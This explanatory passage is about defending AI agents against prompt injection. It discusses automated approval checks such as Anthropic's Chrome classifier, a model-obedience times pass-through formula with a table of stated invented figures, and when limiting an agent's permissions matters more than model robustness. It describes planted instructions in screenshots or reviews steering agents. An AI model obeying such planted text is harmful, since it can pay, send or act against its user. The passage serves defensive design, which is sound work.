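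Companies are therefore automating approval. Anthropic has an automatic check in Chrome that allows lower-risk actions and blocks those that look unsafe. It says that with its current setup and Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests of techniques already known to work. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that auto mode, which spares users most approval requests, is now the default for many customers of Anthropic's coding agent. Automatic checks avoid the problem of user fatigue, but the one in Chrome has access to the latest screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text, so it also needs to resist planted instructions.

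The effect of approvals on the value of a robust model follows from a simple product:

**chance of harm = chance the model obeys × chance the system lets the action through**

The second factor is the chance once the model has obeyed. These figures are invented:

| Model obeys | System lets the action through | Successful attacks per 100,000 planted messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% (no limits) | 1,000 |
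| 1% | 90% (user approves nearly everything) | 900 |
| 1% | 10% (user checks carefully) | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90% (user approves nearly everything) | 90 |
| 1% | 0% (action impossible) | 0 |

With an inattentive user, making the model ten times harder to fool prevents 810 of the 900 attacks. With a careful user, the same improvement prevents 90 of 100. If the agent can't take the harmful action, none of these attacks succeed, so a more robust model prevents no more of them. As models improve, users can also miss a larger share of the attacks that get past the model, since a message subtle enough to fool a very robust model may be more likely to fool the user too.

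### When the model is the remaining barrier

Restricting an agent's permissions matters more than making its model robust when the user can specify the task in advance and the dangerous action is rare or unnecessary. An agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. One that pays regular suppliers can work from a fixed list of bank accounts, with a limit on each payment. A research agent can browse the whole web from a machine with no private data. A more robust model would still help prevent false summaries and wrong answers.

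A model's robustness becomes the main defense against attack when an agent has to read strangers' text, choose its next steps based on that text, and act on something valuable without careful human supervision. Examples include a coding agent that installs unfamiliar packages while it has credentials for a live system, and a personal assistant that browses freely, reads private messages and replies on its own. Removing any one of these abilities would remove much of the reason for using the agent.

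Many jobs contain both kinds of work. An assistant booking a holiday can compare hotels on the open web without access to the user's mailbox, then pay through a form that shows the user the hotel, the dates and the price. Users can more easily take seriously one confirmation for a large payment than a request before every click. The model's robustness still affects which hotel it recommends, since a planted review could steer the choice without triggering any warning.
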